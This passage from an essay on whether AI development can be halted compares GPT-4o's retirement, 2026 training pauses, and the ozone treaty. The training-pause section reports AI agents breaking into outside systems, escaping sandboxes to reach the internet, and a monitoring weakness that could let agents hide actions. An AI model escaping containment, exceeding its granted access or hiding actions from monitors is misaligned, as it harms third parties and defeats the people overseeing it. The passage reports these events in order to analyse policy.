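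OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. Some users protested as before, but the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which would be 800,000 people if it had 800 million users. The percentage understates the model's use among people who could choose it, because only paying customers had that option. If one user in 20 paid, the share among them would be 2 per cent.

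In the six months between the two attempts, users had time to get used to newer models, and OpenAI added settings for adjusting a chatbot's personality. Families also sued the company over deaths they said GPT-4o had contributed to, which gave it another reason to retire the model. So the second withdrawal doesn't prove that notice and a substitute were enough, though both probably helped.

The protest in August made OpenAI reverse its decision within days, but the users were defending one product. Neither withdrawal reduced the amount of AI that OpenAI ran, because the company wanted people to move to its newer models.

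### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped all jobs in its research clusters that ran its most advanced models and could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our research environments* says the company then reviewed the jobs one by one and restarted those it considered safe. It also says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

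OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason for the pause, which was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

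On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company used teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

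OpenAI resumed frontier AI training without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the patches.

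In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI hasn't published how much its pauses cost. For example, if a pause left 100,000 chips idle and each was worth $2 an hour, 11 days would cost about $53 million. A company can use idle chips for other jobs, so the main disadvantage is probably the delay, during which rivals can catch up.

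The pauses show that a leading AI company can stop training for a couple of weeks. They are much weaker evidence that a company could stop for a year, or that a government could make it stop against its will. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since its agents had attacked other people's computers, and it chose when to resume. Also, the work it stopped was training, so ChatGPT's customers could carry on as usual.

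### The ozone treaty

China, Ireland, Texas and OpenAI each acted alone. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer, is the best-known case of nearly every country acting together. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974. Two dozen governments signed the treaty in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

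The treaty gave countries a timetable and let them tighten it as the science improved. Members stopped trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a manufacturer couldn't move to one of them and keep selling to members. Poorer countries got extra time, and richer ones paid into a fund to help them switch. The world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty originally covered. In 2022, a United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

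Some people broke the ban on CFCs. They could hide their factories, but scientists could still measure the gas in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions fell again.

Parts of this could carry over to AI. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, just as a few made most CFCs, and a trade restriction could be enforced through them. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but it would be much harder to tell from outside whether one was training a dangerous model or processing bank payments.

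The biggest difference is that CFCs had substitutes, so a country gave up very little by joining the ozone treaty. AI computing has no such substitute, and a government that agreed to limit it might worry that a rival would use extra computing power for its army. An agreement on safety tests would be more like the ozone treaty.

Rich countries also took 22 years after the chemists' warning to end most CFC production, whereas the American build-out has gone from welcome to bitterly disputed in about two years.

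### Hard to stop, or hardly tried?

| Case | Who acted | What happened to the activity | Main cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | One country | Moved abroad, and partly went underground | Miners' lost income |
| Dublin data centres | One country, mainly around one city | Existing sites grew, some developers turned to gas | Lost or delayed investment |
| Texas data centres | One state | Construction continued at many sites | Delay for some developers |
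| GPT-4o | One company | Users moved to newer models | Angry customers |
| Training pauses | One company at a time | Resumed after days or weeks, while rivals could carry on | Delayed research |
| CFCs | Nearly every country | Almost ended, with some cheating | New equipment and substitutes |

China made a serious attempt to stop cryptocurrency mining, closing mines and clearing out most of the miners within about two months. The recovery of mining elsewhere is therefore good evidence that one country couldn't shrink it worldwide. Texas is poor evidence that data centres are hard to stop, because the order exempted whole classes of project, officials enforced it loosely, and the governor partly reversed it after losing an election. Dublin is stronger evidence than Texas but weaker than China, because it did refuse data centres, but the refusals never applied to companies that already had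 a contract.

Someone who believes that nobody can steer the network might argue that weak restrictions are to be expected, because towns want the revenue, companies lobby, and politicians fear losing investment to other states. On this view, the exemptions are part of what makes the network hard to control. This is plausible for Texas, which competes with every other state for projects. But the argument, like Haff's appeal to a deeper necessity, could explain away any weak restriction.

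What opponents of data centres do when they have power can help show whether people are unwilling or unable to stop them. Texans elected a governor, Hinojosa, who promised to stop new data centres, although they may have voted for her for other reasons. New York has banned projects above 50 megawatts for a year. CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* reports that analysts expect Abbott's late permits to strengthen demands for Hinojosa to take a firm stand.

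She takes office in January 2027. A moratorium that included sites below 75 megawatts and sites with their own power plants, and that stopped construction without permits, would be a much better test than Abbott's. If the projects then moved to Oklahoma or New Mexico, Texas would have steered its own build-out but not the country's, just as China steered Bitcoin mining within its borders but not elsewhere.
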